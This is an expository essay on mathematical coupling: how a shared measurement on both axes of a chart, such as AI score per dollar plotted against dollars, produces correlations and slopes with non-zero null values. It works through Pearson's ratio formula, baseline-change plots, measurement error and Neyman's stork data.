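# Shared variables on both axes of AI progress charts

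## What it means for two axes to share a variable

A chart of AI progress usually plots one quantity against another, such as models' scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) against the computing power used to train them, or the cost of a job against its length. The points can line up because the two quantities go together, as readers infer, or because one measurement was used to calculate both axes. The English statistician Karl Pearson described the second effect in 1897, in a paper about comparing the sizes of organs, and medical researchers now call it mathematical coupling.

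Pearson's demonstration uses three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and plots y/z against x/z for many draws. If x and y have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and z has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, then 500 draws give a cloud of dots that slopes up to the right, with a correlation of about 0.5. The fractions are correlated because they share z, so a large z makes both of them small and a small z makes both of them large.

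The statistician G. Udny Yule retold this with skeletons in a textbook, *Theory of Statistics*. Measure three bones in many skeletons, then shuffle the measurements so that each group of three is a random jumble from different people. Divide two of the bones by the third, and the two ratios will still show a positive correlation, probably close to 0.5. (That is the figure Pearson's formula gives when all three measurements vary by the same percentage.)

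### Correlation, slope and logarithms

A correlation coefficient measures how closely the dots on a scatter plot follow a straight line. It is +1 if they all lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling one, and 0 if they show no straight-line trend. A regression slope measures how steep the line is. The usual method picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the dots, and the slope is the amount that line rises for each unit to the right.

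As Spanos (2016) points out in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, the correlation is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the horizontal quantity and divided by that of the vertical one. So the correlation and the slope always have the same sign, and a shared measurement that pushes one away from zero pushes the other away too.

Many AI charts have logarithmic axes because compute and cost range over many factors of ten. On such an axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If both axes are logarithmic, the slope of the line is called a log-log slope, and it gives the percentage change in the vertical quantity that goes with a one per cent change in the horizontal one. Logarithms also turn division into subtraction, since log(x/z) = log x − log z. Dividing both quantities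 by the same measurement therefore subtracts the same number on both axes, which makes shared measurements easier to spot.

### Listing what goes into each axis

A *raw measurement* is a quantity that someone measured or estimated directly, before combining it with others to make an axis. A *shared term* is a raw measurement, together with its error, that enters the formulas of both axes. *Mathematical coupling* is the association between two axes that arises only because they have a shared term. The *null value* is the correlation or slope the chart would show if its raw measurements were unrelated. Most people assume the null value is zero, which is usually wrong when the axes have a shared term.

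In a standard example from stroke research, X is a patient's score soon after the stroke, Y is the score some months later, and recovery is the difference, Y − X. If X and Y are unrelated and equally variable, X still correlates with recovery at −0.71, according to *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*. Someone who found −0.71 in real patients and compared it with zero would report a strong relationship, but the figure is no evidence that the two scores are related, because it is also the null value, the correlation expected when they are unrelated.

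One can check two axes for coupling by writing each as a formula, expanding it until every symbol is a raw measurement, and listing the measurements that appear in both. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain-stimulation experiments, gives the same advice for scores before and after treatment, which is to suspect coupling when the baseline contributes to both variables. The baseline enters one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, so the expected correlation is negative.

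Axis labels don't always show that two axes share a variable, because one plotted quantity may have been calculated from the other. In research on human metabolism, many studies have plotted the energy people spend on activity against the energy they spend at rest. Often the researchers had not measured activity energy but calculated it by subtracting resting energy from total energy. This put resting energy on both axes, even if the difference had its own symbol. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* reports a simulation of 100 people whose basal (resting) and total energy use were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Subtracting basal from total energy was enough to produce a negative correlation between basal and "activity" energy.

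A chart of AI models might plot score per dollar against dollars spent, with both axes logarithmic. If S is the score and D is the dollars spent, the vertical axis is log S − log D and the horizontal axis is log D, so both contain D. If score were unrelated to spending, doubling D would leave S unchanged on average and halve S/D, so the null value of the log-log slope is −1. A slope of −0.7 therefore means that scores rise with spending, even though the slope is negative.

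Errors in D also matter, so the definition of a shared term includes them. If someone records a cost 10 per cent too high, the dot moves right and down by the same distance. Errors in cost alone would scatter the dots along a line with slope −1.

In a chart of score against release date, the axes share no variable. The vertical axis is the number of questions a model answered correctly divided by the number asked, and the horizontal axis is a date. A rising line on that chart may have other problems, but it isn't a result of coupling between the axes.

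When two axes share a term, the null value has to be calculated, though it may turn out to be zero. For example, researchers comparing two ways of measuring the same thing, A and B, often plot the difference A − B against the average (A + B)/2, so both measurements appear on both axes. A has a plus sign on both axes, which tilts the cloud upwards, while B has a minus sign on one and a plus sign on the other, which tilts it downwards. The covariance, which determines the sign of the slope, is half the variance of A minus half the variance of B, so the two tilts cancel if the variances are equal. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults*, a recent study, handles this carefully. It reports the slope implied by the algebra alongside the observed slope, and does not treat either as evidence that the methods disagree more in fatter people.

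### Four other ways a trend can mislead

It helps to distinguish coupling from other problems with charts because the remedies differ. Each of the four problems below can occur on a chart that passes the check.

Newer AI models tend to accept longer documents than older ones and to solve more mathematics problems, so a chart of one against the other will slope upwards. Developers improved both over the same years, so the slope need not mean that accepting longer documents makes a model better at mathematics. This is confounding, an association between two separately measured quantities that arises because a third, here calendar time, drives both. Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove much of the confounding, but it would not remove the effect of a shared divisor.

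Two quantities that each steadily rise or fall will correlate even if no third quantity connects them. In the classic example, *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) compared the share of English marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.9512. By the ordinary test, with 46 yearly observations, that was 6.45 times the standard error expected if there were no relationship, and the odds against getting such a result by chance were many millions to one.

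Yule thought it silly to explain the correlation by saying that the progress of science had lowered both figures. He considered it "simply a fluke" and blamed the test, which assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. A death rate that has been falling for years violates that assumption. To illustrate the problem, he imagined two identical waves, one running a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But historical records may cover only a small part of the cycle, where each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is nearly always close to +1 or −1. As the window grows, the most extreme correlations move closer to zero, but for any window shorter than the full cycle, the values furthest from zero remain the most common.

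Spanos explains in modern terms that the data break the assumptions of the statistical model behind the test, so the test's stated error rates are wrong. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 per cent might have an actual rate closer to 80 per cent. The warning applies widely in AI, where many of the series people plot have risen year after year.

Some charts show only the models that beat every earlier score, so a line through their points can only go up. Suppose a hundred equally good models came out one after another, and their scores differed only by luck. About five of them, counting the first, would set a record, and a chart of only those five would show scores rising over time. On average, the best of the first ten scores would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the models' true common level, and the best of all hundred about 2.5. Plotting every model would show a roughly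 flat trend.

Benchmark scores have no natural units, because what a point measures depends on which questions somebody chose. Suppose three successive models get 50, 75 and 90 per cent of the questions right. In percentage points, the gains are 25 and then 15, so progress seems to be slowing down. In odds (right answers for each wrong one), the models are at 1, 3 and 9, so growth looks exponential. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the steps are equal and progress looks steady. All three charts rank the models in the same order, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which shape is right. This problem does not involve a shared term, so removing one would not fix it.

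### Spurious for which question?

Pearson called the correlation between the random fractions "spurious". Spanos finds the term vague, and statisticians have argued for more than a century about when it applies. The fractions x/z and y/z do correlate at about 0.5, and knowing x/z for a new draw helps predict y/z. But it is a mistake to draw conclusions about x and y from this correlation.

Yule's *Theory of Statistics* also describes the reverse problem. If two ratios are unrelated, multiplying each by their common divisor will create a correlation between the absolute amounts. For example, wages and rents in current dollars are each a real amount multiplied by the price level, so they can rise together through decades of inflation even if real wages and real rents are unrelated. Here the ratios are the right quantities to compare, and the absolute figures are misleading. According to the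 book, the choice between ratios and absolute amounts depends on which are "the quantities directly determined by the causes under investigation".

A company can use the chart of score per dollar against dollars to see how much score other buyers got for each dollar at larger budgets. But a researcher can't tell from a falling line on that chart whether spending more raises scores, because the line would fall if spending made no difference and also if scores rose less than in proportion to spending.

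## How a shared term produces a correlation

Pearson's figure of 0.5 for the random fractions comes from a formula in his 1897 paper. The formula uses the correlations among the raw measurements and the coefficient of variation of each (its standard deviation divided by its mean). In the random fractions, x, y and z all have a coefficient of variation of 10 per cent.

### Pearson's formula for two ratios

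Suppose a numerator is 3 per cent above its average and its divisor is 2 per cent above its own. The ratio is then about 1 per cent above average. For small deviations this subtraction always works, near enough. Pearson carried the idea through with a binomial expansion, as Tu (2016) explains in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, and arrived at an approximate correlation between any two ratios, x₁/x₃ and x₂/x₄:

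r ≈ (r₁₂v₁v₂ − r₁₄v₁v₄ − r₂₃v₂v₃ + r₃₄v₃v₄) / √[(v₁² + v₃² − 2r₁₃v₁v₃)(v₂² + v₄² − 2r₂₄v₂v₄)]

Here v₁ is the coefficient of variation of x₁, r₁₂ is the correlation between x₁ and x₂, and so on.

In the random fractions, both divisors are z. Since z correlates perfectly with itself, r₃₄ is 1, and all the other correlations are zero. That leaves

r ≈ v_z² / √[(v_x² + v_z²)(v_y² + v_z²)]

If all three measurements vary equally, the formula reduces to v²/2v², which is 0.5.

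An exercise in Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, applies this to Pearson's skull data. Breadth, height and length had coefficients of variation of 3.89, 3.50 and 3.24 per cent. If someone took the three measurements at random from different skulls, breadth/length and height/length would still correlate at about 0.43. This is a little under 0.5 because length, the divisor, varies least. A divisor that varied twice as much as each numerator would give 0.8, and one that varied half as much would give 0.2.

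The formula is an approximation, and the derivation in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* neglects all terms above the second order. Tu gives two conditions for it to work well: none of the means can be zero, and the divisors' coefficients of variation must be small. Kim published an exact formula for the common-divisor case in 1999. For three independent measurements with positive means, it is

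r = w² / √[(v_x²(1 + w²) + w²)(v_y²(1 + w²) + w²)]

where w is the coefficient of variation of 1/z rather than of z.

The difference is negligible for bones but large for quantities that range over many factors of ten. Suppose x, y and z are independent and their logarithms follow a normal curve. If each has a coefficient of variation of 10 per cent, the exact correlation between x/z and y/z is 0.498. If one standard deviation is instead a factor of ten, the exact correlation falls to about 0.005, because a few enormous values dominate the calculation. The logarithms of the two ratios correlate at exactly 0.5 in both cases.

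### The same algebra in logarithms

On logarithmic axes, Pearson's approximate subtraction becomes exact. His formula does too, once the standard deviations of the logs replace the coefficients of variation.

The derivations below also use covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the square of the standard deviation. A regression slope is the covariance of the two axes divided by the variance of the horizontal one. If each axis is a sum or difference of logs, the covariance splits into one term for every pair of logs, one from each axis. A log that appears on both axes is paired with itself, so it contributes its own variance even if all the raw measurements are unrelated.

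The table gives the null values for four common charts when the raw measurements are unrelated and their logs have equal spread. Capital letters stand for raw measurements, and both axes are logarithmic.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Null slope | Null correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/T | T | −1 | −0.71 |
| A/T | B/T | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N | N × D | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Y/X (growth) | X (starting value) | −1 | −0.71 |

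### A ratio against its own divisor

Let a and t be the logs of A and T, and let b be the slope of a on t. The vertical axis is a − t and the horizontal axis is t. Their covariance is Cov(a, t) − Var(t), and dividing by Var(t) gives a slope of b − 1. The slope is −1 if A and T are unrelated, as on the chart of score per dollar, and 0 if A grows in exact proportion to T. Charts that plot the ratio of AI cost to human pay against task length have this form, because the pay depends on task length.

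The null slope is −1 regardless of the spreads of a and t. The null correlation is never positive, but its size depends on the spreads. It equals −1/√(1 + q²), where q is the standard deviation of a divided by that of t. The correlation is −0.71 if the spreads are equal, −0.97 if A varies only a quarter as much as T, and −0.32 if A varies three times as much.

Tu describes a medical example in which researchers evaluated the ratio of two hormones, aldosterone and renin, as a screening test. The hormones had a weak positive correlation of about 0.22, but the ratio had a correlation of about −0.84 with renin. The researchers concluded that the ratio was not independent of renin and so was not the test they wanted. Pearson's formula turns 0.22 into −0.84 if renin varies about 1.7 times as much as aldosterone in percentage terms, so the stronger correlation adds no information beyond the weak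 one and the spreads of the two hormones.

Dividing A by T also changes how well a line seems to fit. Each dot is exactly as far above or below the fitted line on the chart of A/T against T as on the chart of A against T. But the total vertical spread changes, and so does r², the share of the vertical variance that the line accounts for (the square of the correlation). Suppose b is 0.9, the logs of T have a standard deviation of 1, and the dots scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then r² is 0.9 for A against T and 0.1 for A/T against T.

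### Two ratios with a common divisor

When the axes are a − t and b − t (with b now the log of B), the covariance is

Cov(a, b) − Cov(a, t) − Cov(b, t) + Var(t)

If A, B and T are unrelated, the covariance is Var(t) and the slope is Var(t)/(Var(b) + Var(t)). Multiplying A and B by T instead of dividing them gives the same result, because t is then added to both a and b. If T multiplies one and divides the other, the correlation is negative, and it equals −0.5 when a, b and t have equal spreads.

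This assumes that A and B are unrelated to T, which is often false. People usually divide by something because they expect it to matter, as when they divide a country's hospital beds and doctors by its population. Suppose that A and B both grow in proportion to T, apart from independent scatter. Then Cov(a, b), Cov(a, t) and Cov(b, t) all equal Var(t), so the four terms cancel and the ratios are uncorrelated, which means that dividing by T has removed a misleading correlation instead of creating one.

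### A factor against its own product

If P = N × D, then log P is n + d, and the slope of n on log P is (Var(n) + Cov(n, d)) / Var(n + d). For independent factors this becomes

Var(n) / (Var(n) + Var(d))

and the correlation is the square root of the slope.

A country's total income is its population times its income per person. If the two factors were independent, and their base-10 logs had standard deviations of 0.8 for population and 0.5 for income per person, the slope of log population on log total income would be 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.5²), or 0.72. The slope for log income per person would be 0.28. The slope for population is larger only because population varies more from country to country, so it doesn't show that economies grow mainly by adding people.

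The slopes of n and d on log P add up to 1 even when the factors are related, because log P is the sum of n and d. Finding that one factor rises steeply with the product is therefore the same as finding that the other rises slowly. If the axes are swapped and the factors are independent, the slope of log P on either n or d is 1, however much each factor varies.

A plot of an AI model's size against its training compute has a shared term when the analyst calculated compute by multiplying size by the amount of training data. The same algebra, without the logs, applies to a plot of a sum against one of its parts, such as a composite index against one of its components.

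### Change against starting value

On a logarithmic scale, growth from X to Y is log Y − log X, so a chart of growth against starting value plots the ratio Y/X against its own divisor, X. Medical researchers more often subtract the raw scores, but the same algebra applies. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* includes a simulation of 50 subjects, each given two independent random scores. The correlation was −0.039 between the two scores and −0.67 between the first score and the change.

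Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke patients, give the general formula. If r is the correlation between the starting score x and the later score y, and s is the standard deviation of y divided by that of x, then

correlation of x with y − x = (rs − 1) / √(1 + s² − 2rs)

A treatment that adds ten points to everyone's score changes neither r nor s, so this correlation stays the same. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* therefore warns against reading such a correlation as a sign that treatment works better for people with high initial blood pressure.

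When the two scores have equal spreads, the formula simplifies to −√((1 − r)/2). This is −0.71 if the scores are uncorrelated, −0.5 if they correlate at 0.5, and −0.22 if they correlate at 0.9. Plotting the same changes against the later score gives a positive correlation of the same size. Someone could therefore use the same patients to argue both that those who started high fell the most and that those who finished high rose the most.

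The statistician P. D. Oldham criticized this use of starting values in 1962. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs had reported that patients with higher initial pressure improved more, and the researchers inferred that the drugs were more potent in severe cases. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) reports that the association disappeared under apparently appropriate analysis.

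Oldham proposed plotting the change against the average of the two measurements. The coupling cancels if the two variances are equal, as it does when comparing two measuring methods, so any remaining correlation reflects a change in spread. Oldham wrote that the variances will be equal "unless some agent has caused a change of standard deviation between the two occasions".

Goldsmith and colleagues use this argument to defend the disputed claim that stroke patients tend to recover a fixed proportion of the movement they have lost. They simulated four sets of patients on a 66-point scale of arm movement. The last column here follows from their formula.

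| Correlation of starting and later scores | Later variance ÷ starting variance | Correlation of starting score with change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 0.16 | −0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | −0.96 |

The argument is about cases like the third row, where patients start with an average of 30 points and end close together, with an average of 53. The starting scores don't predict who will end up slightly above the others, so critics of the recovery rule regard a correlation like −0.93 as misleading. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that patients who started low really did gain more, and that coupling can't explain why the scores bunched together.

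I think both sides have the arithmetic right but use different null values. If we assume only that the two scores are unrelated, and take the spreads as given, the null correlation is −0.93, which the data match exactly. If we also assume that the spread stays the same, the null correlation is −0.71, and the data depart from it. The second comparison seems better for testing whether low starters gained more. It doesn't show why they did, because patients who reach the top of a 66-point scale also end up bunched together. Goldsmith and colleagues accept that ruling out coupling does not rule out such a ceiling.

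Oldham's method can also mislead in the other direction. Even if each person's true change is unrelated to their starting value, the changes add variance to the later scores, which makes Oldham's correlation positive. Chiolero and colleagues point out that the method estimates how change relates to the value midway between the two measurements, while most researchers want to know how change relates to the starting value.

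Percentage changes need a similar choice of null. The geologist Felix Chayes calculated null correlations for ratios by assuming that the raw measurements were unrelated. Tu objects that scores before and after treatment usually are related, and suggests keeping their observed correlation while assuming that everyone changes by the same percentage on average. If a drug cuts every patient's blood pressure by 20 per cent, the mean and the standard deviation both fall by 20 per cent, so the coefficient of variation stays the same. Tu's null is therefore the correlation that Pearson's formula gives when the coefficients of variation before and after treatment are equal.

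Changing the null value can reverse a conclusion. In 47 cases of gum disease, the depth of the pocket beside the tooth before surgery had a correlation of 0.354 with the percentage reduction afterwards. Compared with a null value of zero, this correlation suggests that surgery shrank deep pockets by a larger percentage than shallow ones. But compared with Tu's null value of 0.63, it suggests that surgery shrank deep pockets by a smaller percentage. In a second example, of 100 HIV patients, the correlation between the initial count of immune cells and the percentage fall was 0.711, against a null value of 0.508. The original conclusion, that patients with low counts had larger percentage increases, still held.

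### Errors in the shared measurement

So far the measurements have been exact. Measurement errors have a separate effect, and its direction depends on whether the error is on one axis or both. Chiolero and colleagues simulated the body mass index of 500 children from age 5 to age 10, with settings that show this difference.

The children's true index at age 5 had a standard deviation of 1.2. Their true gains over five years had a standard deviation of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.6 with the starting value. The true slope of gain on starting value is therefore 0.6 × 1.0/1.2, or 0.5, so a child who starts one unit higher gains half a unit more on average. In one version of the simulation, the measurement errors also had a standard deviation of 1.2, so error made up half of the observed variance.

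Suppose first that a nurse measures each child twice at age 5. The analyst uses one reading for the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the gain, so the error in the first reading does not affect the gain. That error spreads the dots sideways and flattens the line. On average, the slope is multiplied by the share of the horizontal variance that reflects real differences between children, here one half, which gives 0.25. Statisticians call this regression dilution. Errors on the vertical axis alone would add scatter but not change the slope on average.

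Now suppose there is only one reading at age 5, and the analyst uses it for both axes. If a child's reading is one unit too high, the child's point moves one unit to the right and the gain appears one unit smaller. The expected slope is −0.25, so the chart shows heavier children gaining less when they actually gain more.

If k is the share of the horizontal variance that comes from error, then

observed slope = (1 − k) × true slope − k

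When k is one half, the expected slope is 0.25 − 0.5, or −0.25. Chiolero and colleagues also ran a version with much smaller errors (a standard deviation of 0.3), for which k is about 0.06 and the expected slope is 0.41. Blomqvist derived the formula, and anyone who knows k can solve it for the true slope.

On the chart of score per dollar, the observed slope is a weighted average of the true slope and −1, the slope that errors in cost alone would produce. The weight on −1 is the error's share of the variance. The same reasoning works for the other charts. An error in a common divisor moves a dot equally far in the same direction on both logarithmic axes, so it pulls the slope towards +1. An error in N has the same effect on a chart of N against N × D. An error in D moves the dot only sideways on that chart, which shrinks the slope towards zero.

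Moderate errors are enough to create a result from almost nothing. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* takes a true value of 0.01 and assumes that 40 per cent of the variance in baseline scores is error, which it describes as not uncommon for tasks used in brain-stimulation research. The expected observed value is −0.394. As a correlation, that would pass the usual test of significance with more than 25 participants. (The paper applies the formula to correlations as well as slopes. It is exact only for slopes, because a correlation also depends on how much the changes vary.)

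Sorting people into groups doesn't avoid the problem. The same paper splits its 50 imaginary subjects at the median of their first score. The lower half "improved" and the upper half "declined", both with p = 0.008, although every score was random. The paper attributes this to regression to the mean and says that grouping avoids mathematical coupling. But the first score determines each subject's group and is also subtracted to calculate the change, so the shared term seems to me to remain.

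### How large the effect is in simulations

Ecologists often plot variables that share a term. *When is a correlation between non-independent variables "spurious"?* (Brett, 2004) reports simulations of four such plots, built from unrelated variables X, Y and Z: X/Z against Y/Z, X × Z against Y × Z, X against Y/X, and X + Y against Y. Correlations appeared in all four, and the average r² was often above 0.50.

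The correlations were largest when the shared term varied more than the others, as the formulas imply. With equal spreads, the log-scale formulas give an r² of 0.25 for two ratios or two products with a common term, and 0.50 for a ratio against its own divisor. If the shared term has twice the spread of the others, these values rise to 0.64 and 0.80. The values for a sum against one of its parts are the same as those for a ratio against its divisor.

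Sample size made only a modest difference. Collecting more data doesn't remove this correlation, because it comes from the way researchers calculated the axes. A larger sample only estimates it more precisely. If the null correlation is 0.71, 95 per cent of samples of 13 points will have correlations between roughly 0.26 and 0.91. With 103 points the range narrows to about 0.6 to 0.8, which makes the larger sample more misleading to anyone who compares its correlation with zero.

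Brett also varied the measurement error in the shared term. Error did not generate large correlations as long as it was smaller than half the shared term's coefficient of variation, which Brett thought was generally the case. By Blomqvist's formula, error with half the standard deviation of the true values makes up a fifth of the observed variance. On a chart of change against starting value, it moves the slope a fifth of the way towards −1, so a true slope of 0 becomes −0.2. That may be small enough to ignore when asking whether two things are related at all, but not when the conclusion depends on whether the slope is 0 or −0.2. An analyst who estimated the shared quantity instead of measuring it can't assume that the error is below Brett's threshold.

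The published equations for predicting these correlations were accurate for two products with a common factor, inconsistent for X against Y/X, and poor for most cases of X/Z against Y/Z and of X + Y against Y. Pearson's approximation requires divisors that vary little, so the poor results for ratios are not surprising. The poor results for sums are odder, because the correlation between a sum and one of its parts follows exactly from the standard deviations.

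## When a shared term misleads and how to test for it

Statisticians agree on the algebra of shared terms but disagree about whether the resulting correlation is a mistake. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces the argument to Pearson and Yule, who developed the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used over the following century.

### Ratios or raw quantities

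Pearson called the correlation between ratios with a common divisor spurious. Yule replied that this depends on whether the causes under study act on the ratios or on the raw quantities. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the example of two people who independently measure the same objects and both tend to read about a millimetre too high. Their errors in millimetres may be uncorrelated, but their percentage errors will correlate, because a millimetre is a larger share of a small object than of a large one. Neither result is wrong, since one describes absolute errors and the other describes errors relative to the object's size.

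Later writers mostly took Yule's side. The economists Kuh and Meyer (1955), in *Correlation and Regression Estimates when the Data are Ratios*, held that the problem does not arise if the hypothesis was about ratios to begin with. Prairie and Bird (1989) report in *Some misconceptions about the spurious correlation problem in the ecological literature* that Kuh and Meyer considered the phrase "spurious correlation" of "historical interest only".

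Prairie and Bird were writing for ecologists, many of whom had taken Pearson to mean that they should throw out any correlation between variables with a shared term. Liver weight and body weight share a term, since the body includes the liver, but someone who wants to know how liver size varies with body size should plot those two quantities. Prairie and Bird warn instead against "spurious inference", such as using a correlation between ratios to draw conclusions about the numerators. For example, researchers had measured both bacteria and organic matter per gram of dry lake sediment and found that the two were correlated. Prairie and Bird accept the correlation but object to reading it as a link between bacteria and organic matter alone, because both measurements were divided by the amount of sediment.

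*Proportional Recovery After Stroke* goes further and argues that coupling between true values is only a matter of notation. Researchers usually calculate recovery as the later score minus the starting score, but they could equally write the later score as the starting score plus the recovery, which moves the shared term to the later score. Any correlation can look coupled or uncoupled depending on which quantity they define in terms of the others, but its value stays the same.

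That is correct, but there is still a null value, and it depends on which two quantities one assumes to be unrelated. The null correlation of −0.71 between starting score and recovery assumes that the starting and later scores are unrelated. If instead the starting score and the recovery are unrelated and equally variable, the starting score correlates with the later score at +0.71. Someone has to judge which of these assumptions describes the absence of an effect, because the answer doesn't follow from the algebra.

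Errors in the shared measurement are a problem on either view, so Prairie and Bird defend correlations between ratios only if the ratios don't share a large measurement error. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* makes the same exception, though it says the effect of such errors should be negligible in most stroke data. Even someone who cares only about the ratios therefore has to check how accurately the divisor was measured.

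### Neyman's storks

The statistician Jerzy Neyman agreed that the correlation between two ratios was real, but said the problem was how people used it. In his best-known example, from 1952, a friend wants to find out whether storks bring babies. Neyman invented the friend's data on 54 counties, according to R Documentation's *Neyman's Stork data*. Larger counties have more women, babies and storks, so the friend divides the numbers of storks and babies by the number of women.

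The counties come in six groups of nine. Within each group, every number of storks occurs once with every number of babies.

| Women (10,000s) | Storks | Babies | Average storks per 10,000 women | Average babies per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 or 4 | 10, 15 or 20 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 4, 5 or 6 | 15, 20 or 25 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5, 6 or 7 | 20, 25 or 30 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 6, 7 or 8 | 25, 30 or 35 | 1.75 | 7.5 |
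| 5 | 7, 8 or 9 | 30, 35 or 40 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 8, 9 or 10 | 35, 40 or 45 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

Counties with fewer than 1.7 storks per 10,000 women have an average of 7.1 babies per 10,000 women. The average is 9.2 in counties with 1.7 to 2.1 storks per 10,000 women, and 11.7 in counties with more than 2.1. The two rates correlate at 0.62 across all 54 counties. But among counties with the same number of women, those with more storks have no more babies, which undercuts the friend's conclusion that storks have some mysterious influence on the birth rate.

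The reason is that the average number of babies in a group is 10 + 5W, where W is the number of women in tens of thousands. Dividing by W gives a birth rate of 5 + 10/W, which is still higher in small counties. The number of storks is roughly 2.3 + 1.1W, so the stork rate also contains a multiple of 1/W. In general, if storks follow a straight line with intercept a (the value at W = 0) and babies follow one with intercept c, and the scatter around the two lines is unrelated, then

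covariance of the two rates = a × c × variance of 1/W

The rates correlate positively if the intercepts have the same sign and negatively if they have opposite signs. If either intercept is zero, the correlation disappears.

Neyman instead recommended the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after subtracting from each the part that a linear fit to a third quantity predicts. For storks and babies, with the number of women as the third quantity, the partial correlation is exactly zero.

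Neyman also described a real study of whether American railways charged enough to cover their costs. The study divided each railway's expenses, freight traffic and passenger traffic by its length, then fitted a regression. For 1923, this put the cost of additional traffic at $7.30 per thousand ton-miles of freight and $30 per thousand passenger-miles. Neyman's colleague Evelyn Fix then made up data for 189 railways in which expenses were unrelated to traffic among railways of the same length. The same calculation on her data gave $7.99 and $32.87. The study's critics had raised several objections, but none had noticed that dividing by length could produce estimates like these.

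### When dividing by a third variable works

Dividing a quantity by a third variable removes that variable's influence if the two are roughly proportional, meaning that when plotted against each other they scatter around a straight line through the origin. Kuh and Meyer derived the exact conditions under which the correlation between two ratios equals the partial correlation between their numerators. They also gave conditions for good regression estimates from ratios, and thought that data on many units at one time would meet these more often than data on one unit over many years.

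The psychologist Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains the role of the intercept with an argument that draws on the sociologists Glenn Firebaugh and Jack Gibbs. Start with a regression on the raw quantities:

babies = α + β × women + γ × storks + error

Dividing everything by the number of women gives

babies/women = α × (1/women) + β + γ × (storks/women) + error/women

The divided equation has the same α, β and γ as before, so ratios are not wrong in themselves. Dividing is better if the scatter grows in proportion to the number of women, because it evens the scatter out. But regressing one rate on the other without the 1/women term is a mistake, because it assumes that α is zero. In Neyman's data, storks appear to affect births when the term is left out, but their coefficient is exactly zero when it is included.

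The intercept α that matters is the one found by extending a line through the actual data, and it need not be zero even though a county with no women has no babies. Franz argues that a relationship can be a straight line over the range of the data and bend somewhere below it. For example, a car's fuel use rises steadily with distance on long trips, but short trips use more fuel per mile, so it would be unfair to compare the miles per gallon of a car used for short trips with that of one used for long trips.

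Doctors have made the same mistake with standards for normal values. In 1949 J. M. Tanner showed that the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat rises with body weight along a line with a positive intercept. Doctors who judged patients against the average volume per kilogram would therefore find light people above the standard and heavy people below it. Tanner wrote that some patients with deviant values may have had no disease, only a statistical artefact.

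Two quantities are proportional if their log-log slope is 1, which is easy to check. Franz cites a study of recreational runners whose speed over five kilometres was proportional to their maximum oxygen uptake to the power 1.01, divided by their body mass to the power 1.03. Both exponents are so close to 1 that oxygen uptake per kilogram is a reasonable summary. By contrast, animals' total metabolic rate rises as about the 0.75 power of body mass, so their metabolic rate per kilogram still falls with body mass, as about its −0.25 power.

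Dividing only one side of a regression can also mislead. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, extended the old warnings to regressions with several explanatory variables, where dividing only the outcome by one of those variables can, among other problems, distort the coefficients of the others. In Neyman's county data, regressing the birth rate on the numbers of storks and women gives a stork coefficient of −0.5, as though each stork prevented half a birth per 10,000 women. The regression allows for a straight-line effect of women, but dividing births by women makes that effect curved, and the stork numbers happen to account for part of the difference between the curve and the line. With 54 counties the coefficient is not statistically significant (its standard error is about 0.4), but a larger sample of similar counties would make it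 so.

The term "mathematical coupling" dates to 1981, when the surgeon Joseph Archie warned his colleagues about what he called "mathematic coupling". In a typical case from intensive care, the oxygen delivered to a patient's tissues is the heart's output multiplied by the oxygen content of arterial blood. Doctors often calculate the oxygen consumed by multiplying the same output by the difference in oxygen content between arterial and venous blood. An error in measuring the heart's output shifts both figures in the same direction, so a doctor might conclude that delivering more oxygen makes the patient use more.

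### Going back to the raw quantities

The simplest correction is to plot the raw quantities against each other, but publications don't always include them. Plotting them also brings back whatever the division was meant to remove. For example, the raw numbers of storks and babies correlate at 0.83, more strongly than the rates do, because large counties have more of both.

It isn't always obvious which quantities are the raw ones. Plant ecologists have a rule that in crowded stands of a single species, the average weight of a plant varies as the −3/2 power of the number of plants per square metre. They often calculate average weight by weighing everything in a plot and dividing by the number of plants, which puts density on both axes. Prairie and Bird point out that the usual remedy, plotting total weight against density, is open to the same objection, because total weight is average weight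 times density. If we ignore errors, the two charts contain the same information, since a slope of −3/2 on the average-weight chart is a slope of −1/2 on the total-weight chart. If total weight is unrelated to density, the null slope on the average-weight chart is −1, and the rule predicts a steeper slope. Errors do affect the charts differently. If the ecologists weighed the whole plot and counted the plants, a miscount affects both axes of the average-weight chart but only the density axis of the total-weight chart.

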